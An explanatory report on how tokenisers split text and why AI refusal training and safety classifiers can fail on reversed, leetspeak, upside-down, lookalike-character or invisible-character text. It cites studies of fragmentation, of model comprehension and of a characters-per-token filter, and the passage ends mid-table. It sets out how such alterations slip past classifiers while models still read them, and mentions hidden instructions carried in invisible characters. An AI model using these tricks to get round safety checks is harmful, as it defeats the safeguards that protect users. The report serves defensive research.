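# Tokenisation and the failure of AI safety guardrails on altered text

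## How does a language model split text into tokens, and how is it trained to refuse?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by estimating which token comes next, based on the text so far. Tokens are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, ranging from a single byte to a whole word. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most companies that offer these models to the public also train them to refuse harmful requests. This training is sometimes less reliable on altered text, in which someone has reversed, replaced, respaced or respelled the characters but a reader can still recover the meaning.

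Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, so *water* can be written as *w4t3r*. Anyone who knows the convention reads both as the same word, but a language model receives numbers. A toy tokeniser that has learned only four chunks turns *water* into the single number 259 and *w4t3r* into five numbers: 119, 52, 116, 51 and 114. The two lists share no numbers, so the model has to learn any link between the spellings from its training data. It may learn the link well enough to work out the word but not well enough for its refusal training to carry over.

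### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Characters are usually turned into bytes with UTF-8, which 98.5% of websites use, according to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). UTF-8 gives each character between one and four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each (*w* is 119 and *4* is 52), Cyrillic letters take two, and the letters of Hindi and Sanskrit take three. The Cyrillic letter *а* looks the same as the Latin *a* in most typefaces, but its bytes are 208 and 176, while the Latin letter is the single byte 97. Firestone and colleagues point out that every tokeniser gives different tokens to strings that differ only in such lookalike characters, because their bytes differ.

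A tokeniser that used single bytes as tokens could encode any text with only 256 of them, but the sequences would be long, and long sequences take more computation and put related words further apart. A tokeniser could instead use whole words, but it would miss many of them. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) explains that translation models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while people keep producing names, compounds and inflected forms that a fixed vocabulary doesn't include.

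Current models use a vocabulary of single bytes or characters plus many longer chunks. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports that these vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. Some tokenisers, including those of Llama 3 and of OpenAI's models since GPT-2, build every token out of bytes. Others, such as Gemma's, build tokens out of whole characters and fall back on single bytes for a character they lack. Both kinds can therefore encode any character. Firestone and colleagues illustrate the fallback with Gemma 3, which uses three one-byte tokens for the "multiocular o", an Old Church Slavonic letter that occurs in one fifteenth-century manuscript.

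Each token has an identification number, which the model uses only to look up a row in a table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each vector has 7,168 entries. The identification numbers carry no meaning, so two tokens with consecutive numbers are no more likely to be similar than any other two. A token's vector contains information about its spelling only to the extent that the model learns it during training.

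### Byte-pair encoding

The most common way to choose the chunks is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to split words. BPE has a learning phase, which the developer runs once, and an application phase, which then runs on every text.

The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes as its tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, adds that token to the vocabulary, and counts again. The developer sets the number of rounds, and the final vocabulary is the starting set plus one new token per round. Suppose the text consists of twelve words: *water* five times, *wax* four times, *term* twice and *ten* once. Four rounds go as follows.

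| Round | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | *water* after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w + a | 9 | wa, t, e, r |
| 2 | t + e | 8 | wa, te, r |
| 3 | te + r | 7 | wa, ter |
| 4 | wa + ter | 5 | water |

If the 256 byte values are numbered 0 to 255, the new pieces are numbered 256 to 259, and *water* is 259.

To split a new text, the tokeniser cuts it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them, regardless of how often each pair occurs in the new text. The word *later* was not among the twelve, but the merges from rounds 2 and 3 still apply to it, so it becomes l + a + ter. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the algorithm learns the pieces *low* and *er* from *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, and can then split the unseen word *lower* into two sensible parts.

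In *w4t3r*, no neighbouring pair is on the list of merges, so the five bytes stay separate. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) describes how common words tend to stay whole, while words with rare combinations of characters break into smaller units. Fragmentation is the splitting of a word that normally forms one or two tokens into more and shorter ones. BPE fragments an altered word because the string was rare in the text from which the tokeniser learned its merges, not because it detects a misspelling or a disguise.

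This problem can affect ordinary writing too. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite Petrov and colleagues, who found that the same content needs up to fifteen times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece is the tokenisation method used by BERT, a Google model from 2018 that developers mostly use to classify text rather than to write it. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, describe its rule as longest match first. The tokeniser starts at the beginning of a word, takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits, and continues from where that entry ends. It marks pieces that continue a word with ##, so *johanson* may become johan + ##son. If nothing fits at some point, the tokeniser discards the partial result and replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token. In one of their examples, the vocabulary has pieces for *a*,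 *b* and *c* but none for the *z* that follows, so *abcz* becomes "unknown". In byte-level BPE, by contrast, a strange character disrupts the merges around it, but the model still receives the other letters.

Unigram, which Kudo proposed, treats splitting as a question of probability. Every token in the vocabulary V has a probability p, and the probability of a split into tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product

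P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ).

The tokeniser outputs the split with the highest P among all those the vocabulary allows. If *wa* has probability 0.01 and *ter* 0.02, the split wa + ter scores 0.0002. The single token *water* scores higher than this split if its own probability is above 0.0002. Unlike BPE, which builds its vocabulary up, Unigram begins with a large set of candidate pieces and removes some of them. It estimates how much worse the whole training text would score without each piece, keeps perhaps the best 80%, and repeats until the vocabulary has the intended size. It never drops single characters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the older Google model T5 and the model XLNet among those that use Unigram, and says the GPT, Llama and Mistral families use BPE.

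### One string, many tokenisations

The toy vocabulary contains the pieces w, a, t, e, r, wa, te, ter and water. Seven sequences of these pieces spell *water*, including the single token water, wa + ter, w + a + ter, and the five separate letters. All seven turn back into the same text. BPE outputs only the single token, which is the standard tokenisation of the string (papers say "canonical"). The other six are non-standard.

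The same holds for real vocabularies. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of *penguin*, which Llama 3 splits into p + enguin, although peng + uin is also valid. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 ways to split the word *Tokens* with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the paper's own abstract.

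Different splits of the same text are different inputs to the model. Kudo gives the example of "Hello World", which is encoded with the same vocabulary as 13586, 137, 255 when the first split comes after *Hell*, and as 320, 7363, 255 when it comes after *H*.

A non-standard tokenisation splits the same characters in different places, while altered text changes the characters. Producing a non-standard tokenisation requires control over the token sequence, which someone typing into a chat window does not have. When the text is altered, the tokeniser splits the new string as usual, so the five tokens of *w4t3r* are its standard tokenisation. In both cases the model receives a longer sequence of shorter and less familiar tokens in place of the single token *water*, so experiments with one can inform the other. But altered text also loses some of the original letters, so a result for one need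 not hold for the other.

Language models are trained almost entirely on standard tokenisations. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal practice. A tokeniser that always splits the same string in the same way never produces the alternatives. BPE-dropout skips merges at random, so that a model is trained on several splits of each word. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of large models seldom use this method because it slows training.

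There are small exceptions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes tokens that combine punctuation with a line break. These caused trouble when a prompt ended without a line break, so the developers randomly split some of them during training. *DeepSeek-V4* kept this practice, which applies to punctuation and does not affect ordinary words.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that a model still gives non-standard sequences some probability, even though none appeared in its training. That probability is usually tiny, and for the word *Tokens* the standard split gets nearly all of the total. But the standard split is not always the most likely. For *tongueless*, Google's Gemma model gave about 52% to tongue + less and 47% to the standard split, which divides the word in less natural places. These probabilities measure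 how likely a model is to produce a sequence, not how well it understands one it receives as input.

### How training produces refusal

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Training then adjusts the model to raise the score of the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-V4* was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Web text includes typing errors, slang and some leetspeak, so pre-training usually includes altered spellings of common words, though far less often than the standard spellings. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions.

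In supervised fine-tuning, developers teach the model to answer instructions by training it on examples of an instruction followed by a good response. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, by convention, only the response counts towards the error, so the model learns which responses go with which instructions but is not trained to write instructions. Preference training, which usually comes next, uses pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one labelled. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

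Developers teach a model to refuse mostly through the data they use in these later stages. They include harmful requests paired with refusals, and comparisons in which a refusal is rated above an answer. They also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, because otherwise the model starts to refuse requests it should help with (over-refusal). After enough of this training, the model responds to a harmful request by scoring the opening words of a refusal higher than those of an answer, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening.

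A refusal is a learned response to patterns in the vectors, not the result of checking a list of forbidden words. How far it extends beyond the training examples depends on what the model has generalised from them. If nearly all the harmful requests in those examples use ordinary spelling, the model has had little direct practice at refusing anything else. Steger and colleagues report a similar argument, that fine-tuning on small, tidy datasets with standard tokenisation leaves a model vulnerable to other tokenisations that its pre-training had partly prepared it for. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish whether the fault lies with the tokeniser or with the choice of examples.

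### Refusal by the model and blocking by a classifier

When a user gets no answer, the cause may be a safety classifier, a separate model that many services add to label text as safe or unsafe. It can check the request before the main model starts, the reply before the user gets it, or both. When it labels something unsafe, the service blocks it and typically shows a fixed message.

The main model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other reply. A classifier produces a label or a score, and the service's operator decides what score is high enough to block. The two have separate training data and may have separate tokenisers. If a classifier built on BERT screens the input to a model with byte-level BPE, a word with one character outside BERT's vocabulary is replaced entirely by an "unknown" token for the classifier. The main model receives the same word as a string of short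 tokens and may still be able to piece it together.

Someone who tests a commercial service from outside sees only whether an answer came back. They may mistake a classifier's block for a refusal by the model, or blame the model's training when the classifier should have caught the request. Researchers who run a model with published weights on their own machines can leave the classifier out and measure the model's refusals directly, or test a classifier alone on the same requests.

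## What happens to the tokens when a word is reversed, turned upside down or respelled?

The toy tokeniser's four merges, w + a, t + e, te + r and wa + ter, turn *water* into a single token. In the reversed word, *retaw*, the neighbouring pairs are r + e, e + t, t + a and a + w. A merge joins two pieces only in the order in which the tokeniser learned them, so t + e does not apply to e + t, and the word stays as five tokens. In *w4ter*, the digit replaces the *a* and rules out w + a, but t + e and te + r still apply, giving w + 4 + ter. The upside-down form, *ɹǝʇɐʍ*, has five characters of two bytes each. None of the merges involves these bytes, so the tokeniser outputs ten one-byte tokens.

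Characters per token is a simple measure of fragmentation. It is 5 for *water*, 1 for *retaw*, about 1.67 for *w4ter* and 0.5 for the upside-down form. A value below 1 means that the average token covers less than one character.

An alteration can keep the word's bytes but prevent the merges, so the word splits into several tokens. It can replace some or all of the bytes, which usually splits the word too. Or it can leave the word's token intact and add other tokens beside it. The table shows the toy merges applied to an example of each kind. A space or an invisible character counts as one character.

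| Form of *water* | Tokens | Characters per token | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | water | 5 | None |
| Reversed (*retaw*) | r, e, t, a, w | 1 | Splits the word |
| Upside down (*ɹǝʇɐʍ*) | ten single bytes | 0.5 | Replaces every byte |
| Leetspeak (*w4ter*) | w, 4, ter | 1.67 | Replaces one byte and splits the word |
| Cyrillic *а* in place of the Latin *a* | w, 208, 176, ter | 1.25 | Replaces one byte with two and splits the word |
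| Space inside (*wa ter*) | wa, space, ter | 2 | Splits the word |
| Invisible character inside | wa, 226, 128, 139, ter | 1.2 | Splits the word |
| Invisible character after the word | water, 226, 128, 139 | 1.5 | Adds tokens beside the word |

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of merges, and some of them happen to fit parts of an altered word, so the word usually splits into fewer tokens than it has letters. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared fourteen existing tokenisers and trained a small model with each. One example is *doctro*, a typing error for *doctor*. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for *doctor* and splits the misspelling into doct + ro, while Llama 3.2's splits it into do + ct + ro. A tokeniser called Comma splits even the correct spelling, into do + ctor, and splits the misspelling into doc + tro, so the model still receives two tokens,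 but both are different.

Tokenisers normally split some words even in unaltered text. Twelve of the fourteen tokenisers average between 1.14 and 1.44 tokens per English word and split between 10% and 34% of the words in ordinary English sentences.

### Reversed text

Reversing English text changes the order of the bytes but replaces none of them. The reversed word splits because the tokeniser learned its merges from text with letters in their usual order. BPE can learn either order equally well. If the toy tokeniser learns from the same twelve words spelled backwards, its merges are a + w, e + t, r + et and ret + aw, with the same counts as before (9, 8, 7 and 5). *Retaw* is then one token and *water* is five. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that in general, reversing a body of text keeps the frequency of every neighbouring pair and only swaps the order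 within the pair, so with enough data BPE should learn nearly the same vocabulary with each token spelled backwards.

A real tokeniser does find some familiar pieces in reversed text. *Ten* becomes *net*, a common word, and *level* doesn't change. Many frequent pairs of English letters are also frequent in reverse, such as *er* and *re* or *on* and *no*. A vocabulary that contains *ret* (as in *return*) and *aw* (as in *law*) could encode *retaw*, the reverse of *water*, in two tokens, which is 2.5 characters per token instead of 1.

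Reversing the whole text, rather than each word separately, also reverses the order of the words and moves the closing full stop to the beginning. The letters within each word come out the same either way, so the fragmentation is similar.

### Upside-down letters

Programs that produce upside-down text replace each letter with a different character that looks like the original upside down, because plain text has no setting for rotating letters. Most of these characters come from phonetic notation, such as *ɹ*, the symbol for the usual English *r* sound. The programs also reverse the order of the characters so that the text reads correctly when the reader turns the page upside down.

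Some letters are still ordinary letters when turned upside down. The letters *o*, *s* and *x* look the same, and *n* and *u* turn into each other, so *noon* becomes *uoou*, which still uses one byte per letter. The word *water* has no such letters, so it is close to a worst case.

Five two-byte characters can produce at most ten tokens. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) points out that tokens in a byte-level vocabulary are chunks of bytes, not characters, so a single token can hold half a letter. If the tokeniser learned its merges from text that included many dictionary pronunciations, it may have merged the two bytes of *ɹ* into one token. If each of the five characters had such a token, the upside-down word would take five tokens, at 1 character per token. It could take fewer only if the vocabulary also had tokens that span several of these characters in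 this order, and few texts contain such sequences apart from phonetic transcriptions and upside-down writing.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar pattern with special logic and maths symbols. The tokeniser it examines splits them into rare byte-level pieces, while the same operators spelled in plain letters take one or two common tokens.

### Leetspeak

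Leetspeak usually replaces one byte with another, and the unchanged letters can still form familiar pieces, such as the *ter* in *w4ter*. How much the word breaks up depends on how many letters change and where they are. In the toy vocabulary, *wat3r* would become wa + t + 3 + r, because the merges t + e and te + r both need the missing *e*.

Unlike the toy tokeniser, most real ones cut the text into coarse segments before they apply any merges. These segments are typically words, numbers and punctuation marks, and no merge can cross the boundary between two of them. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, many tokenisers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, make a cut wherever letters meet digits. This rule splits *w4ter* into w, 4 and ter, so it takes at least three tokens, however often it appears in the training text. Leetspeak therefore fragments partly because it is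 rare and partly because of the rule about digits.

Tokenisers have different rules for several digits in a row. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) tests tokenisers on leetspeak in which *water* becomes *w473r*. The tokenisers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 keep up to three consecutive digits together, so they can encode the word as w + 473 + r if they have a token for 473. Those of Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 always separate digits, so they need five tokens. The multilingual models mBERT and BLOOM have no fixed rule for digits, so their vocabularies can include tokens that mix digits with letters.

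### Lookalike characters

Lookalike characters also change a word's bytes. Replacing the *a* in *water* with a Cyrillic *а* puts two bytes where there was one, so the tokeniser can no longer merge w + a. Only the final *ter* still forms its usual piece.

Unicode offers many such characters. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the substitutes available for the characters of 40 language varieties. They were studying watermarks, hidden signals that identify where a text came from, which can be written by choosing between characters that look alike. A character with k interchangeable forms can carry log₂ k bits of hidden information. English text averages 4.78 bits per character, which corresponds to about 27 forms (2^4.78).

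Substitutes from another script, such as the Cyrillic *а*, differ from compatibility variants, which are versions of the same letter in a different style or width. Full-width letters, for example, exist so that Latin text lines up with Chinese or Japanese characters. Each takes three bytes, so *ｗａｔｅｒ* could need fifteen byte tokens, or 0.33 characters per token. Unicode's mathematical bold and italic letters take four bytes each, so the same word could need up to twenty tokens, or 0.25 characters per token.

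### Spaces and invisible characters

Adding a space inside a word leaves its original bytes unchanged but separates letters that would otherwise merge. Most tokenisers start a new segment at a space, so they cannot join the two halves of *wa ter*, even if their vocabularies have merges for both. Many also attach the space to the token that follows it. Altıntaş and colleagues note that many modern vocabularies have different tokens for *hello* with and without a space before it. The second half of *wa ter* may therefore become a token for " ter" instead of the *ter* that appears inside longer words.

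Spaced out as *w a t e r*, the word takes nine tokens in the toy vocabulary, four of them for spaces. A tokeniser that attaches each space to the next letter needs only five. The text has nine characters, so this gives 1.8 characters per token, compared with 1 for *retaw*, even though the letters are completely separated in both. Characters per token therefore understates how far the spaced word has broken up, because the added spaces raise the character count.

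Moving a space can also rearrange tokens without adding any. In a Turkish example from the same work, *gün sayısı* ("number of days") becomes *güns ayısı*. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the correct phrase into g + ün + say + ısı and the faulty one into gün + s + ay + ısı, four tokens each time.

Nemecek and colleagues treat invisible characters as additions to the text, not replacements. The zero-width space is three bytes long but takes up no room on the screen. Placed between two letters of *water*, it blocks a merge and splits the word. Placed after the last letter, it leaves the token for *water* intact and adds at most three tokens after it. Eleven of the fourteen tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared have a token for zero-width characters, so the character adds only one token. The byte-level model ByT5 uses three tokens, and the tokenisers of mBERT and XGLM remove the character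 or convert it to a standard form.

Such characters occur in ordinary writing. Persian and several South Asian scripts use zero-width characters to control how neighbouring letters join. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found unusual narrow spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. Some readers took these for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI described them as a side effect of training. Some programs remove zero-width characters when text is copied and pasted, and others keep them, so two copies that look identical can produce different tokens.

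*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that applies 68 alterations to text, including lookalike characters, leetspeak, typing errors and layout changes, so that researchers can test models on them. It separates out the alterations that add instructions in invisible characters, because these change the text's content as well as its form. A person would not see the added text on screen, but the tokeniser still encodes it.

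### Unicode normalisation

Software can undo some alterations before the tokeniser applies any merges. Unicode often has more than one way to encode what readers see as the same character. For example, *é* can be a single character or an *e* followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a common form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. NFD separates letters from their accents, and NFC then recombines them, so that every *é* has the same encoding. These two forms unify only characters that should always look and behave the same. NFKD and NFKC also replace compatibility variants, including full-width, circled, superscript and mathematical letters.

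NFKC first replaces each character with the simpler characters listed for it in a table, repeating this until nothing more can change. It then puts any accents into a fixed order, and finally combines letters and accents into single characters where Unicode has them. The table lists a plain *w* for the full-width *ｗ*, so *ｗａｔｅｒ* becomes *water* and the toy tokeniser outputs one token instead of fifteen. The same happens to mathematical bold letters. A few variants become something other than the plain letter. For example, the single character ⒲ becomes the three characters (w), so a word in this style still splits after normalisation.

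NFKC does not affect most of the other alterations in this section. No normalisation form changes ASCII text (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation), so reversed words, words with ordinary spaces inside them and most leetspeak stay the same. NFKC also keeps the Cyrillic *а*, which looks like the Latin *a* but is a separate letter, and the phonetic letters in upside-down text, which are separate letters too. Altıntaş and colleagues list upside-down text among the styles that NFKC cannot undo, together with underlining, strikethrough and added accents. NFKC has no replacement for the zero-width space, so a tokeniser that removes it does so by an additional rule.

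For English, NFKC folds most of the available substitutes. When Nemecek and colleagues excluded letters from other scripts, languages written in the Latin alphabet kept 93 to 95% of their capacity for hidden information. But the few substitutes from other scripts include those that look most like the originals. A separate Unicode standard lists characters that people could confuse and maps each group to a shared form. That mapping covers the Cyrillic *а*, but it is a different operation from NFKC.

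Few widely used tokenisers apply NFKC. Ten of the fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues examined apply no Unicode normalisation, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3. Qwen 3 and Aya use NFC, and TokenMonster uses NFD. Only XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022, uses NFKC. *MoTo* (2026) likewise reports that most popular tokenisers leave the text as it is. This is a change from earlier practice. *SentencePiece* (2018) describes a widely used program for building tokenisers that applies NFKC by default.

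Developers have a reason to avoid normalisation, because it discards information that the tokeniser cannot recover. For example, NFKC changes 2⁵ to 25. *MoTo* adds that NFKC removes distinctions between characters that matter in Arabic, Persian and Japanese. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) recommends that tokenisers be fully reversible, and its own tokenisers use no normalisation. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and compares it to converting everything to lower case, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. A service can still normalise a copy of the text for checking and give the model the original, but full-width letters then reach the model as unusual tokens.

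### Characters per token in real tokenisers

To measure fragmentation, Zychlinski and Kainan altered each of 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets in five ways: reversal of the whole text, leetspeak, a cipher that moves every letter three places along the alphabet, and two standard computer encodings, Base64 and binary. They calculated the characters per token of every prompt with the tokenisers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They report 101,844 altered prompts, although five versions of 19,816 prompts would make 99,080. They don't explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the overall pattern.

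Their worked example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the original into 128 tokens and the letter-shift cipher version into 294. The cipher replaces letters one for one and keeps the spaces, so the length stays the same while the average number of characters per token falls from 4.8 to 2.1. The average stays well above 1 because the scrambled words contain many short strings that happen to match the tokeniser's merges.

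For each tokeniser they found the number of characters per token that best separates the plain prompts from all the altered ones. They plot the distributions without giving averages, but their statistical tests indicate how far apart the groups are. The test statistic t is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. For two groups of the same size n,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n),

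where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the prompts in each group vary. A large n makes t large even when the groups overlap heavily. Dividing t by √n, which is about 141 here, removes this effect and leaves the distance between the averages in units of the combined spread, √(s₁² + s₂²). The last two columns of the table give that distance.

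| Tokeniser | Best dividing value (characters per token) | Distance, plain to reversed | Distance, plain to leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

At these distances the groups hardly overlap. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the dividing value of 2.92 correctly classifies 99.4% of plain and reversed prompts. It correctly classifies 99.6% when plain prompts are paired with leetspeak, the cipher or either of the two computer encodings. The simplest explanation for these four identical figures is that practically all the prompts altered in these ways fall below 2.92, and the errors are the same few plain prompts each time. If so, about 0.8% of the plain prompts fall below the value, and about 0.4% of the reversed ones lie above it.

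With all four tokenisers, leetspeak is further from plain English than reversed text. Either its average is lower or its values vary less, but the published statistics don't show which. A lower average would fit how tokenisers work, because reversed words can still match merges of several letters, while most tokenisers split a word at a digit. The mapping that Zychlinski and Kainan used also changes many of the most common English letters, so leetspeak that replaced fewer letters would probably be closer to plain text.

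Upside-down text was not among the five alterations. Its phonetic letters take two bytes each, so text made up entirely of them has at least 0.5 characters per token. The ratio would be near 1 if the vocabulary had a token for each letter but few for combinations. Both values are well below all four dividing values. Upside-down text that keeps ordinary spaces and letters such as *o* and *s* would score somewhat higher.

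Zychlinski and Kainan propose using a low number of characters per token as a signal for filtering prompts, but unaltered text can also have a low value. GPT-2's tokeniser, which learned its merges mainly from English, splits the three-character Chinese greeting 你好吗 into six tokens. That is 0.5 characters per token, the same as for the upside-down *water* in the toy vocabulary.

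## Can models still understand words split into unusual tokens?

A model gives harmful help in reply to an altered request only if it understands the request and does not refuse it. If it can read only one altered request in twenty, at most one reply in twenty can be harmful, however weak its refusals are. The other nineteen will be confused or irrelevant, and a count of harmful answers would class them as safe. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (Daniel and Pal, 2024) observed that some small models seemed to resist unusual characters only because they could not read them. The maximum possible rate of harmful answers therefore rises as models get better at reading altered text.

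Researchers usually measure comprehension with harmless questions about science, general knowledge or arithmetic. Because these questions don't call for refusal, a drop in accuracy when the tokens change probably means the model understands the text less well.

### The same text with different token boundaries

The cleanest kind of test keeps the text the same and changes only the token boundaries. Zheng and colleagues ran such a test on 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), of which 11 are multiple-choice and nine require written answers. Each model answered the questions three times, using the standard tokenisation, a split drawn at random from all those finer than the standard one, and one token per character.

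The three models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All three had undergone instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the share of its normal performance that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks. The last two columns give accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions.

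| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters | ARC-Easy, standard tokens | ARC-Easy, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 91.3% | 69.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 85.4% | 36.4% |

Qwen lost little accuracy even when every word was split into single letters, an input unlike anything in its training. OLMo did much worse, and the averages understate its loss because they include correct guesses. Most ARC-Easy questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% of them right. OLMo's score on this benchmark fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, which means it kept 43% of its accuracy but only 19% of its lead over guessing (11.4 of 60.4 points). Qwen kept 95% of its lead. On Winogrande, Qwen scored 46% with standard tokens, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the share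 of accuracy it kept there has little meaning.

All three models kept more of their performance on written answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes its reply in standard tokens whatever the prompt looks like, so by the middle of a written answer it has some normal text to build on. On a multiple-choice test, the model has to answer immediately, without that text.

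Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words, such as *their* and *there*. The edit changed about fifty answers on each model tested, but it corrected roughly as many answers as it made wrong, so average accuracy barely changed.

Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to vary how finely text was split into tokens, raising the chance of skipping each merge from 10% to 90%. The models generally kept less of their performance as the token sequence grew longer relative to the standard one.

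For some tasks, though, shorter tokens help, because they expose spelling that a long token hides. With one token per character, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters in a word, from 49.7% to 57.4% at inventing phrases to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped digits in threes from the right, as people do (1, 000, 000), instead of using the standard grouping from the left (100, 000, 0).

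### Understanding a prompt and replying fluently

A base model, which has had only pre-training, responds to a prompt of single-character tokens with garbled text. Zheng and colleagues measured this in two families of models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They scored the spelling of each reply by how many of its words were among the 10,000 most common in English, and the grammar by how many mistakes it contained. On scales where 1 is perfect, no base model scored above 0.317 for spelling or 0.260 for grammar. One garbled reply was still on the right subject. The prompt mentioned having guests at home and asked for a recipe for canjeero, a kind of flatbread, and the reply began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on, in the same spelling, about guests and the home.

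Two further tests with Llama-3.1-8B examined understanding separately from writing. In one, the researchers gave the model a word in a non-standard tokenisation and asked it to repeat the word with any typing errors corrected. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other, the model saw a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way, and had to say which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both versions could usually recognise the words but could barely tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake.

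Zheng and colleagues conclude that the base model continues the prompt in its apparent style, including any mistakes. Instruction tuning teaches the model to reply in clean prose however the request is written. Much of the improvement they measured was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

To find out which part of fine-tuning matters, the researchers trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways. Normal fine-tuning gave a spelling score of 0.786. When they removed the formatting that separates each instruction from its response, the score fell to 0.07. When they kept the formatting but replaced the instructions with the opening words of the responses, the score was 0.181. The model apparently needs both real instructions and a marked boundary to learn that its reply doesn't have to imitate the request.

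Models learn to recognise fragmented words during pre-training, which includes little or no practice at refusing, and learn to turn that recognition into usable answers during the fine-tuning that makes them helpful. This matters for guardrails because a base model that understood a harmful request split into unusual tokens would probably answer with gibberish, whereas a tuned model can answer clearly unless it refuses. Refusal may or may not carry over to unusual splits as well as fluency does.

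Models find it harder to recognise fragmented words when the context gives few clues. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) split 20 words typical of harmful requests into fragments and asked five models to complete a sentence saying what each word refers to. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered 60% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B 45%, Mistral-7B 40%, Qwen-3-4B 35% and Gemma-3-4B 30%.

The probe has no baseline for guessing, but a random guess at an open-ended question would seldom be right. The ranking is uncertain because the probe used only 20 words. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78% for the best model and about 15% to 52% for the worst. The scores are well below the 90% in the repetition test, where the letters were unchanged and the prompt included an instruction to correct mistakes. A complete request offers more clues than a single word, so 30 to 60% may understate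 how often these models would understand a full request.

### Extra characters between the letters

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) started from the problem of cheating in online exams. They inserted invisible characters into exam questions, so that a candidate would see nothing unusual, but a language model would receive corrupted text if the candidate pasted the question into it. The invisible characters split words and also add meaningless tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers first tested splitting alone on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems.

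| Model | Standard tokens | One token per character |
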